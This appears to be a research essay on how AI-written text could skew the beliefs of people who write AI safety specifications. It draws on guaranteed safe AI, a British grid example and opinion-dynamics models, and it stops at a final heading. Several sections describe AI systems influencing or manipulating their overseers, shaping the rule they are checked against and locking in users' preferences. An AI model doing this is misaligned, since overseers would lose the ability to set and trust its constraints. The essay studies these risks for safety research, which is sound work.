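# How AI-Generated Content Could Influence the People Who Write AI Safety Constraints

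## What a safety specification is, and how AI-written text can reach its authors

AI safety constraints are the written rules that an AI system must obey. Some are mathematical statements that a computer can check. Others are technical standards, laws, or documents in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Constraint authors, the people who write, approve or revise these rules, read papers, summaries, search results, news and each other's drafts, some of which AI systems now help produce. If this material skews their sense of what is safe or reasonable, it could also skew the rules, even if no AI system helped write them. No study has measured this effect on constraint authors, so any estimate of its seriousness has to rely on evidence about other people and other texts.

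The issue matters most for plans whose safety depends almost entirely on a written rule. The clearest case is guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs meant to give AI systems the kind of quantitative assurance that engineers expect of aircraft or nuclear plants.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) builds the approach from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. The safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. The specification should encode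 society's own criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

A power grid makes a convenient example, and Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, uses one too. Great Britain's grid runs at a frequency close to 50 hertz. When a large power station fails, the frequency drops, and if it drops far enough, relays automatically cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. Suppose an AI controller decides every half hour how much battery power to hold in reserve. The world model would consist of equations for how fast the frequency falls after a loss of a given size, together with a probability for each kind of loss. The specification might be a single line:

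P(frequency falls below 49.2 Hz at some point in the year) ≤ 1/23

The verifier checks the controller against the modelled failures and issues a certificate if it can show that the inequality holds. Nobody has to trust the controller, or whatever AI system found the proof, because a small, simple program can check the certificate.

People still have to choose frequency as the quantity to monitor, set the limit at 49.2 Hz, and decide that crossing it about once in 23 years is tolerable. They also have to decide which failures to include in the world model. Dalrymple's essay states that the assurance lasts only while the real grid stays consistent with the model, so operators would keep monitoring the grid after deployment.

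For a faulty world model there is at least a rough discount. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a system proven to meet its specification over those steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A year has 17,520 half hours. With an ε of one in a million, the controller's guarantee is worth about 98%; with one in 100,000, about 84%. The formula has no matching term for a badly chosen specification. If the tolerable rate should have been one breach in 200 years, the proof for one in 23 is just as valid and the customers are just as exposed. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest checking a system against several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. That hedges between the candidates on the table, but the candidates still have to come from somewhere. (Whether a proof could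 also cover the AI system's own influence on that choice is a harder problem.)

The framework also allows for AI systems to help write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification on a scale from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Level 3 is a handwritten specification for a few tractable properties. At Level 5, an AI system synthesises the parts and humans audit all of them. Level 6 is a comprehensive handwritten specification, which takes substantial effort. They also anticipate AI systems that propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree.

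### Who the constraint authors are

The figures in the grid example are real, and their history shows roughly how many people are involved in setting a constraint. They appear in Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), in which the British energy regulator approved a new policy for managing frequency. The National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid, had proposed holding 200 megawatts more of fast-acting reserve. It calculated that this would cut the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 hertz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. It also wanted to lower the system's minimum inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines that slows any change in frequency. The operator consulted the industry and got seven responses. A standards panel then voted, with four in favour and three abstaining. Ofgem ran its own consultation and commissioned an outside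 review from a professor of power systems. It refused approval in December 2025 and granted it in May 2026, after the operator had filed a supplementary report.

That decision did not involve an AI controller. But if one ever runs the British grid with a proof that it meets its specification, that specification will presumably start from numbers like these, and everyone who shaped them will count as a constraint author or be one step removed from one. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* is a project to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid with AI agents, and one of its aims is to fit those agents to a safeguarded workflow of this general kind.

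Legislators write constraints too. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* (2014) set a reliability standard of three hours' expected loss of load a year, and ministers must presume that figure when they decide whether to hold an auction for generating capacity. Advisers also take part in this process. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reports that it held discussions with the operator, the energy department and the regulator while the operator was still preparing its annual capacity recommendations.

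AI developers have their own constraint authors, the staff who write the documents that govern how a model should behave. These documents are specifications in a looser sense, written in ordinary language and based largely on material from outside the company. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) lists the United Nations' declaration of human rights and industry best practice among their sources. Best practice depends on what people in a field currently write and say, so an author who follows it takes in whatever has shaped that field's opinion.

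Another group, the formal specifiers, works in mathematics and logic. Many of them belong to one British research programme, which is the most developed attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice.

### Safeguarded AI and its revision

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing a power grid. The programme's project list includes 22 theory projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes their teams' task as defining languages in which teams of humans "and, later, AI systems" can write world models and specifications.

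The programme changed course in November 2025. AI capabilities had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and ARIA dropped an £18 million plan to train specialised models because general models would probably acquire the same skills. Ammann, who had taken over as director, set out the revised programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Three of its points directly concern the people who write constraints.

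Ammann observes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Proof used to be the laborious part. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, puts the effort of verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines of code, at about 27 person-years. As that effort falls, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in the statement of what to prove. *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, and it funds a team of attackers partly for that reason. It also counts the working knowledge of infrastructure operators as essential to getting specifications right, so operators are another group of readers whose views end up in the specification.

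The thesis also plans for human-AI teams to develop specifications by moving back and forth between informal intentions and formal text. AI tools would draw out what stakeholders want and expose hidden assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that specifications "reflect choices" about acceptable risk, and wants those choices to be ones the affected public would endorse on reflection. But an assistant that helps people articulate their goals is also well placed to shape those goals. The thesis lists the reliability of AI models among its open questions.

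Ammann now considers a timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than ARIA did in 2024, and the programme has turned towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a result, people scattered across companies, regulators and engineering teams will probably write the specification for powerful AI, rather than a single, well-guarded committee. Each group will have its own reading habits, and rules about what authors may read will be harder to enforce across so many groups.

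### Kinds of influence

Direct influence happens through an author's own exchanges with an AI system, for instance when she asks it to draft a clause or lets it complete her sentences. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites an experiment on ordinary writing in which opinionated writing assistants shifted what people wrote and the attitudes they held afterwards, often without their noticing.

Ambient influence is the influence of AI-produced material that reaches an author through literature, search, news or other people. The author may never have used a chatbot. She and the colleague who sent her a text may both be unaware that AI helped write it.

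The other distinction concerns purpose. An undirected lean is a consistent tilt in AI-produced text that no one chose for its effect on authors. For example, a model's training might lead it to habitually present the middle position in a dispute as the sensible one. Directed influence is text that someone produces to influence opinion. Its source could be a company that wants a lighter rule, a government, or an AI system acting on its own goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes the deliberate use of AI content to manipulate others from harms that arise without that intent. It adds that hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day, and that much of the influence is benign or even beneficial.

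An accurate summary that brings an author up to date on battery failures influences her and improves the specification. Mistakes that vary in direction are a lesser worry, because they tend to cancel out across many readers. The main concern for a constraint author is a bias that does not come from the evidence and points the same way each time. It could make rules too strict as easily as too loose.

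### From a search page to a clause

Britain's grid standard has the kind of gap that people fill from background reading. It permits brief excursions outside the normal frequency range only if they are reasonably "infrequent", and leaves the operator's report to define that word. Keith Bell, the professor Ofgem commissioned, could not find a clear definition in the report. Bell's *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026) recommends a sector-wide discussion of what combination of probability and impact is acceptable.

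In this invented example, a working group has to put a number on "infrequent". An engineer outside the group, who is writing a paper on practice abroad, types a question into a search engine and gets an AI-written summary above the links. The summary states that operators generally accept about one serious dip every twenty years. Its sources disagree, with some operators accepting one every ten years, some one every thirty, and two rejecting the measure altogether. The engineer opens the first link, sees nothing that contradicts the summary, and writes that one every twenty years is common international practice, citing the linked page. Readers of the paper can't tell that the figure came from an AI summary, because the paper has a human author and cites a human source. Some months later, a member of the working group who is avoiding AI tools while the group does its work reads the paper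 and puts one every twenty years into the draft clause as a starting point. Respondents to the consultation argue for eighteen or twenty-five years, but the group keeps twenty. A verifier later proves, correctly, that the controller complies with the clause.

AI output enters papers that constraint authors have reason to read. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how frontier AI developers change their published safety frameworks, is based on a coding of 710 commitments. It discloses that Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass of coding and ran the reliability checks. The author designed the measure, made the first coding decisions and wrote the text, and nothing suggests that the results are biased. But the second coders were also Claude models, so their agreement with the first pass could not reveal a bias that all Claude models share.

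Expert text also ends up in rules, sometimes nearly word for word. Bell asked the operator to republish its report with evidence that its simulations had been validated and a clearer account of its probabilities. Ofgem described the supplementary report that won approval as offering "clearer evidence of simulation validation" and more transparency about probabilities. Bell's review is an example of the system working well, and there is no sign that AI-written text played any part in it. It shows only that few steps separate an expert's document from a regulator's decision.

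When constraint authors never touch the AI system, review gives some further protection against a bad specification, but this depends on the reviewers having formed their views independently of the authors. In the grid case, a panel, two consultations, a regulator and an outside professor all examined the policy, and an odd number would have had to get past every one of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats specifying what a system should do and validating that this is desirable as separate tasks, which gives a second chance to catch a bad specification. But reviewers in a small field read much the same papers as the authors they review, and a consultee who doubts the figure of one in twenty may well look it up on the same search page.

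## Whether a safety proof can cover the AI system's effect on its own specification

A verifier takes the specification as given. In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues provide in an appendix, the specification S is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model W and a policy π, the rule the system follows in choosing its next action. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For a simple rule the result might be:

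P_W(π violates S) ≤ δ

In the grid example, S is the limit of 49.2 hertz and δ is 1/23. The constraint authors choose both, so δ effectively belongs to the specification too. The definition does not describe how they choose. In practice their choice depends on what they believe, and their beliefs depend partly on text that π or earlier models may have produced:

π and its predecessors → text → authors' beliefs → S

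So π is both the system under test and one of the causes of the test, and the inequality has no term for π's influence on the test. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that if a system's operation forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them.

### A valid proof of a weaker rule

Suppose that a group of authors who read only human-written sources would tolerate one breach in 30 years. AI-written summaries put normal practice at one in 10. The authors do not adopt that figure, but they give it a quarter of the weight:

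¾ × 1/30 + ¼ × 1/10 = 1/20

The specification writers set the maximum yearly probability of a breach at 1/20. Reserve costs money, so the controller holds just enough to stay at that limit, and the verifier certifies it. The chance of at least one breach in ten years is now about 40%, compared with 29% under the rule they would otherwise have written. The proof is correct, so an auditor who rechecked every line would find no error.

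If the summaries were right and there were good reasons to tolerate more breaches, 1/20 would be the better rule, and the proof would be the same.

Since the specification can take the policy as an input, the people who write it could in principle add a clause limiting how much the system's own text may influence them. But whoever sets the limit reads the same summaries, which could influence where they set it. The verifier would also need a model of how the writers respond to text.

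### Fixing the specification in advance

The simplest fix is to settle S before the system starts running. Nothing π writes afterwards can change the rule the verifier checked π against. This works for a system with no predecessors and a rule that nobody will ever revise.

Most AI systems have predecessors. If a grid controller were built on a general-purpose model, earlier models in the same family would have been writing summaries for years before anyone met to write the controller's specification. The world model has to cover only future effects, so it need not cover those earlier summaries.

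Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This protects against an outdated world model, but people can also revise S at each renewal, when the system has already been in use for some time. If the people writing S in the example start each revision from their previous figure and again give the AI summaries a quarter of the weight, they will tolerate one breach in 16 years after the first revision and about one in 14 after the second.

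Refusing to revise also has a drawback, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines for AI systems that serve a single person. The paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for reward, by letting the person's standards change, partly in response to what the agent does. In its main example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob would score each such step at −100 now, but at +100 once converted.

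Training the system on Bob's initial standards is safe if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system's best policy is to keep him one and to convert him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking Bob for his standards again may not help, since he will ask for more of the same. Training on whatever Bob thinks at each moment is no better. Over three or more steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him to a conspiracy theorist, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

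The parallel with specifications is loose, since a specification sets limits and does not give the system a quantity to maximise. But a frozen specification likewise preserves whatever influence its writers had absorbed before it was frozen, and one that follows their current opinion leaves the system able to influence it through them.

### Putting the authors in the world model

If the system's effect on the people who write its specification matters, the world model could include them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which lists ways each person might behave, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. This makes sense for a pedestrian, because a self-driving car should avoid her whether she stops, walks on or runs,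 and physics limits how far she can get.

Constraint authors, however, behave by writing S. If the world model allows them to write anything, the set includes a rule that no controller can keep, such as one forbidding frequency ever to depart from exactly 50 hertz. The worst case is then:

max over all S′ of P_W(π violates S′) = 1

That is true of careful and reckless controllers alike, so the bound doesn't show that a controller is safe. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. Each objective either rewards objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives accepts a policy only if every version of the user the system could produce would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

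A narrower set would give a usable result. If there were good evidence that AI-written text could have loosened the authors' tolerance by a factor of at most 1.5, the verifier could check the controller against 1/30 whenever the authors wrote 1/20. Engineers often add safety margins of this kind. But the factor has to come from measurement, and nobody has measured it in constraint authors. A margin on one number also can't make up for a missing clause. If the summaries had led the authors to overlook voltage, a stricter limit on frequency would still leave voltage unconstrained.

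### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to keep the proof as it is and train the system so that it gains nothing from influencing the people who write its specification. This approach draws largely on research into recommender systems, which can raise their accuracy either by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The researchers were concerned about a learner that exploits these shifts against its designers' wishes. A learner can have an incentive to do this, because it would improve the score, and still not learn to do it even with ample training. The incentive is then hidden,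 but a change in the training method can reveal it.

They built two small tests. The first was a prediction task with two targets, in which the correct answer was always zero. A deliberately wrong prediction above 0.5 for one target made the other easier to predict at the next step. The second was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its past self. Defecting always earned half a point more immediately, while cooperating earned a full point more in the next round. They told the agent to count only the present reward, so it should always have defected.

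Ordinary learning algorithms mostly passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed both tests, although each learner's goal had not changed. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed even without population-based training, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, reduced failures to near the baseline in most settings.

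It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, which was built so that users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further, but the extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed about 60%.

The market may be the nearest equivalent to population-based training for constraint authors. Developers keep the model lines that meet their safety rules and drop or rework the others. If some models' text happened to loosen the rules, those models' successors would meet them more easily. Nobody would have to intend this selection, but it would be slow and very noisy, and the experiments don't show that it happens.

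Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove such incentives by design. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Their example is a person's political beliefs, and an author's view of tolerable risk seems to qualify too. In their method, the designer draws a diagram of cause and effect, removes every path that runs from the system's actions through the delicate part, and rewards the system only for what it achieves along the remaining paths.

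In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The modified agent's reward is calculated as if the person had stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. The same method would calculate a model's reward as if the constraint authors' beliefs had developed without the model's text.

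Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control the delicate part, but they note that the resulting policy may still systematically affect it as a side effect. When they tested this in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, the modified objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

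The main limit on this repair is that an undirected lean can influence authors without any incentive to do so. Suppose that human raters reward a model for short, clear summaries. Describing the two grid operators that reject a common measure takes an extra sentence each, so the model learns to leave them out. Its readers conclude that the field agrees, even though nobody rewarded the model for softening a rule. The repair also does nothing about a company that uses an AI system to write lobbying material, since the incentive is the company's own.

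Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the delicate part must be unlikely to harm it. They admit that stability is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. Experts who write specifications can presumably think critically too. But if a few similar models write much of what these experts read, the influences on them may not pull in many directions.

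The method requires an estimate of how the specification writers' beliefs would have developed without the system, which is difficult to produce in practice. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect along the remaining paths, so the method relies on simulation and further assumptions.

### Which influence counts as corruption

Authors often have good reason to change their minds, but all these repairs treat such a change as damage. If an AI system discovers that a battery fails more often in cold weather than its makers believed, the authors ought to change their minds. Krueger and colleagues make the same allowance for good arguments and evidence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. The *International AI Safety Report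 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

One could compare what the specification's authors believe with what they would have believed had the system not existed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) define influence this way but do not treat all influence as bad. Used as a test for corruption, the comparison would wrongly count the battery finding as corruption. A world without AI text is also an imperfect standard, because human lobbyists could still distort the specification. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that written statements of value, including the constitutional principles that developers give their models, are open to slogans and political lobbying.

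Intent looks like a more promising test, but it would miss influence that nobody chose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves the term "manipulation" for influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. That covers a fake survey of grid operators but not an unintended bias in the AI's output, however much the bias weakened the rule. A test based on incentives has a similar gap. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, without any reward for influencing people. An incentive test could also flag honest influence, since a system rewarded for preventing blackouts has an incentive to tell authors the truth about batteries.

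Many accounts of manipulation require it to be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers the guilt trip as a counterexample, since it is manipulative even when the target can see what is going on. Hidden influence can also be harmless, as when an author reads an accurate table of failure rates in a paper whose use of AI nobody disclosed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. This is closer to what one wants from an expert reader, but she can scrutinise only the evidence in front of her. Ten accurate case studies of grids that tolerated frequent dips without trouble would each survive her scrutiny, but she would have no chance to examine the grids that nobody mentioned.

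Some tests depend on whose interests the influence serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts two AI agents that prompt someone to stand up. One does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, and the other does so mainly to satisfy an insurer, which may be exploitative. But public consultations rely on interested parties, and a battery maker's true evidence about a rival's product belongs in the record even if it serves the maker's interests.

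Another candidate is what people would endorse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, counts a value judgement as distorted when the AI changes it in ways that do not reflect the user's authentic values. Bob's case shows the problem with this standard, because he gives opposite answers before and after his conversion. Existing values can also be the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that public health bodies treat a preference for smoking as a legitimate target for change, because misinformation and addiction helped form it. An author who sincerely gave no weight to blackouts in remote villages might write a better rule after hearing an argument that conflicted with her values.

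Under a procedural test, the specification's author would instead pass if she could have slowed or reversed the change. She would pass if she chose her own reading and could have stopped at any time, even if every search had returned the same slanted summary.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the most exact criteria in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They studied an agent that learns its goal while acting, and asked when it can tamper with the learning. The same question applies when the learners are the people writing the constraints. They call a learning process unriggable if nothing the agent does changes the expected result. For constraint writers, this would mean that AI text could sway them on a given occasion, but not in a predictable direction on average. The summaries in the grid example would fail this test because they always pull towards one breach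 in ten years.

The paper's own counterexample comes from chess. A coin toss will decide whether the agent plays white or black, and whether it is rewarded for a white or a black win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is easy. On the grid, text that made authors lax where reserve is expensive and strict where it is cheap could benefit whoever pays for the reserve without changing the authors' average tolerance.

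The stricter criterion, uninfluenceability, requires the learned goal to depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals it. If the child knows the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, choosing whom to ask determines the career. A regulator deciding which professor to consult is in much the same position, because two honest experts can differ on how much risk to accept, yet few people would call an ordinary choice of adviser corrupt.

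This last criterion works best for the factual parts of a specification. How often a battery fails in the cold does not depend on who writes the specification, and anyone can check a summary against the test records. No such records exist for how many blackouts a country should accept. People settle that by deliberating, and if AI-written text has already shifted the deliberation, an auditor has no independent answer to compare the result with.

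## Mathematical models of how AI-written text shifts a community's opinion

Constraint authors get much of their sense of what is normal from colleagues, who get theirs from other people in the field. If many of these people use the same slightly biased AI tool, the bias could fade or build up as they talk to each other. Opinion dynamics, a branch of mathematical sociology, models this process with equations for how people average one another's views. Three recent papers add an AI system to such equations. Nobody has fitted any of the three models to constraint authors, so they can show what would make the influence large or small, but not how large it is.

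### An AI system that edits what people write to each other

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, start from a standard model that Noah Friedkin, a sociologist, and Eugene Johnsen, a mathematician, published in 1990. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1. For the grid, 0 could be the strictest limit on frequency dips that anyone proposes and 1 the loosest. At each step, a person moves to a weighted average of her starting opinion and the opinions she perceives around her:

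x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

Here λ_i is person i's stubbornness, the weight she keeps on her starting opinion. W_ij is the share of her attention that goes to person j. The function f describes how the AI system changes an opinion as it passes from writer to reader. The system could be a tool that polishes a writer's draft or one that explains the finished text to a reader. Without AI, f(x) = x.

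For the mathematical results, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a straight line:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν is the AI system's neutral point. An opinion at ν passes through unchanged, and every other opinion moves towards ν, by a tenth of the distance when m = 0.9. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds opinion ν.

Under these assumptions opinions settle down. If x* is where they settle without AI and x̃ is where they settle with it, then:

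x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹(I − Λ)[ν1 − Wx*], where C = (I − Λ)W

Λ is a matrix with each person's stubbornness on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The square bracket compares ν with what each person would have heard from her neighbours without AI. The inverse matrix equals I + mC + m²C² + …, so it adds up the effect on readers, on the people who read those readers, and so on. If ν is higher than what each person would otherwise have heard, every opinion rises.

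The one-off bias is the average shift from a single pass through the AI system, before people influence one another. It equals (1 − m)(ν − x̄), where x̄ is the average starting opinion. The long-run shift has a simple form if everyone is equally stubborn and each person receives as much attention in total as she gives:

average shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

Conversation amplifies the bias when the fraction is above 1, which happens whenever m(1 − λ) > λ. Since m is less than 1, this requires λ to be below one half. The long-run shift is therefore smaller than the one-off bias if people give their starting opinions at least as much weight as everything they hear from others.

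Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the model on real social networks, including a Twitter network of about 81,000 users. They replaced the straight line with curves fitted to edits that Google's Gemma 3 made to human posts. They compared a population in which 60% of users passed everything they wrote through the AI system with one in which nobody did. On the topic of abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, and when starting opinion was almost evenly split and the AI system favoured the smaller side.

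The figure of 8.9 is a maximum over many settings. In the straight-line formula, a factor that large would require λ to be about 0.1 or lower, meaning people are barely attached to their starting opinions. The fitted curves don't have to follow that formula, and a ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is close to zero.

The underlying model, which leaves out AI, has done reasonably well in tests on people. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite several studies in its support, including one on book clubs and one on the negotiation of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The Paris negotiation is fairly close to constraint writing, since the delegates were agreeing on a text. No one has yet tested the version with AI in this way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform.

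### An author who reads no AI-edited text

The same formula gives a rough idea of what an author would gain by avoiding AI-edited text. The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper.

If λ = 0.3, m = 0.9, ν = 0.8 and the average starting opinion is 0.4, the one-off bias is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, so the community's average rises by about 0.076, to 0.476. About 90% of that rise happens in the first five rounds, although a round has no specified length in the model.

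Now suppose one author in this community starts at 0.4, is as stubborn as everyone else, and reads only what people really think, with no AI editing. Her opinion settles at:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.476 ≈ 0.453

Her opinion has shifted by about 0.053, or 70% of the community's shift. She reads no AI-edited text, but her opinion still moves because the people who wrote what she reads have changed their minds.

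The result depends heavily on stubbornness. In the table, m, ν and the starting average stay fixed, and the isolated author has the same λ as her community.

| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Community's shift | Isolated author's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.189 | 0.171 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

In each row, isolation removes a fraction λ of the shift, from 10% in the first row to 70% in the last. This λ is the community's, not the individual author's. A stubborn author in an easily swayed field will shift less than her colleagues, but avoiding AI-edited text still removes only a small part of the influence that reaches her. Isolation removes the largest share in a field where people hold on to their views, but the influence there is small even without isolation.

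The example assumes that she had formed an opinion before the shift began. If she joins the field afterwards and starts from the prevailing view of 0.476, reading unedited text will keep her there. The example also assumes that she reads a representative sample of her colleagues' writing. A group of authors who started at 0.4 and read only each other would not shift, though they would miss everything the rest of the field learned.

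Using less AI reduces the community's shift in opinion, but less than proportionally. If the AI system edits a random half of what people write, the one-off bias halves to 0.02, but the community still shifts by about 0.042, 55% of the original shift.

The shift is not necessarily an error, since the right answer could be 0.8.

### An AI system that learns from opinions it has shaped

In that model the AI system never changes, but real developers retrain their systems, partly on text by people who have read earlier AI output. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this feedback loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* and ask whether people still reach the right answer.

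Each person gets one noisy but unbiased observation of some unknown quantity, such as how often a type of battery fails. No further evidence arrives. The best available estimate is the plain average of all the observations, but nobody can see them all. People instead keep averaging the beliefs of those they listen to, together with the AI system's output a(t):

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

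a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_j α_j p_j(t)

T_ij is the weight person i gives person j, and β_i is how much person i relies on the AI system. The training weight α_j is how much person j's beliefs count in the system's data. ρ is the share of the system's previous output that carries over, so a low ρ means the system updates quickly. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, which is a weighted average of the original observations. The AI system has no bias of its own in this model, so it can only change how much each person's observations count.

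Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own group. In an example that uses their formulas with illustrative numbers, the majority is twice the size of the minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. The majority made two thirds of the observations, so it should have 67% of the weight. Without AI it gets 76%, because its members keep hearing their own views repeated. When everyone gives the AI system 20% of their attention, with ρ = 0.5, the majority's share depends on how much of the training weight comes from each group. If half comes from each, the majority's share falls to 64%, which is closer to 67%. If 80% comes from the majority, its share rises to 78%, and if only 30% does, its share falls to 55%. Both are further from 67% than the share without AI.

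An equal split worked well there, but it does harm in a community that mixes more. If links within a group are only 1.2 times as likely as links between groups, the majority has 68% of the weight without AI, which is nearly right, and 63% with AI.

A developer can't know exactly how divided a field is or how much each part of it relies on AI. The main theorem therefore concerns whether any training weights would beat having no AI across a whole range of divided communities and at every level of reliance. A range of suitable weights exists if ρ is above a threshold, ρ*, and essentially none exist if it is below. The proof assumes that the range includes very divided communities and shows that the threshold is at least one half, so a system whose next output depends at least half on current beliefs always fails this test.

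The theorem rules out choosing safe training weights for a fast-updating AI system without knowing the community. An appendix shows that for any single, known community, some weights still improve the outcome, whatever the updating speed.

If both groups rely on the AI system equally, training data that favours the majority too heavily is harmful in every case the paper considers. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the harm begins once the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight. In AI safety, the majority could be developers and academics, who publish a lot, and the minority could be grid operators, who publish little. Nobody has measured the training weights of these groups. An AI search summary that draws on last week's posts is probably closer to a fast-updating system than a model retrained once a year is.

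Acemoglu and colleagues compare this single, global system with local ones that each learn about one topic from the group that knows it first-hand. Under their assumptions, people learn more about both topics with local systems than with no AI, at any updating speed. If a global system replaces the local ones, people learn less about at least one topic.

To prove this, suppose the truth about each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about it start at 0. With one global system, the long-run belief about the majority's topic equals the majority's share of influence, w, so the error is 1 − w. The long-run belief about the minority's topic is 1 − w, so the error there is w, and the two errors add up to 1. With local systems they add up to less than 1, so the global system must have a larger error on at least one of the two topics.

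This result relies on the unusual assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0, which others average in as if it were an informed estimate. Experts usually wouldn't give full weight to a battery chemist's opinion on cyber attacks. The result also requires each group to rely more on the system for its own topic than the other group does. The practical suggestion is still sensible, since a grid working group might be better served by a tool that draws on operators' incident records than by a general chatbot that draws on everyone's opinions.

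### Confidence that grows faster than evidence

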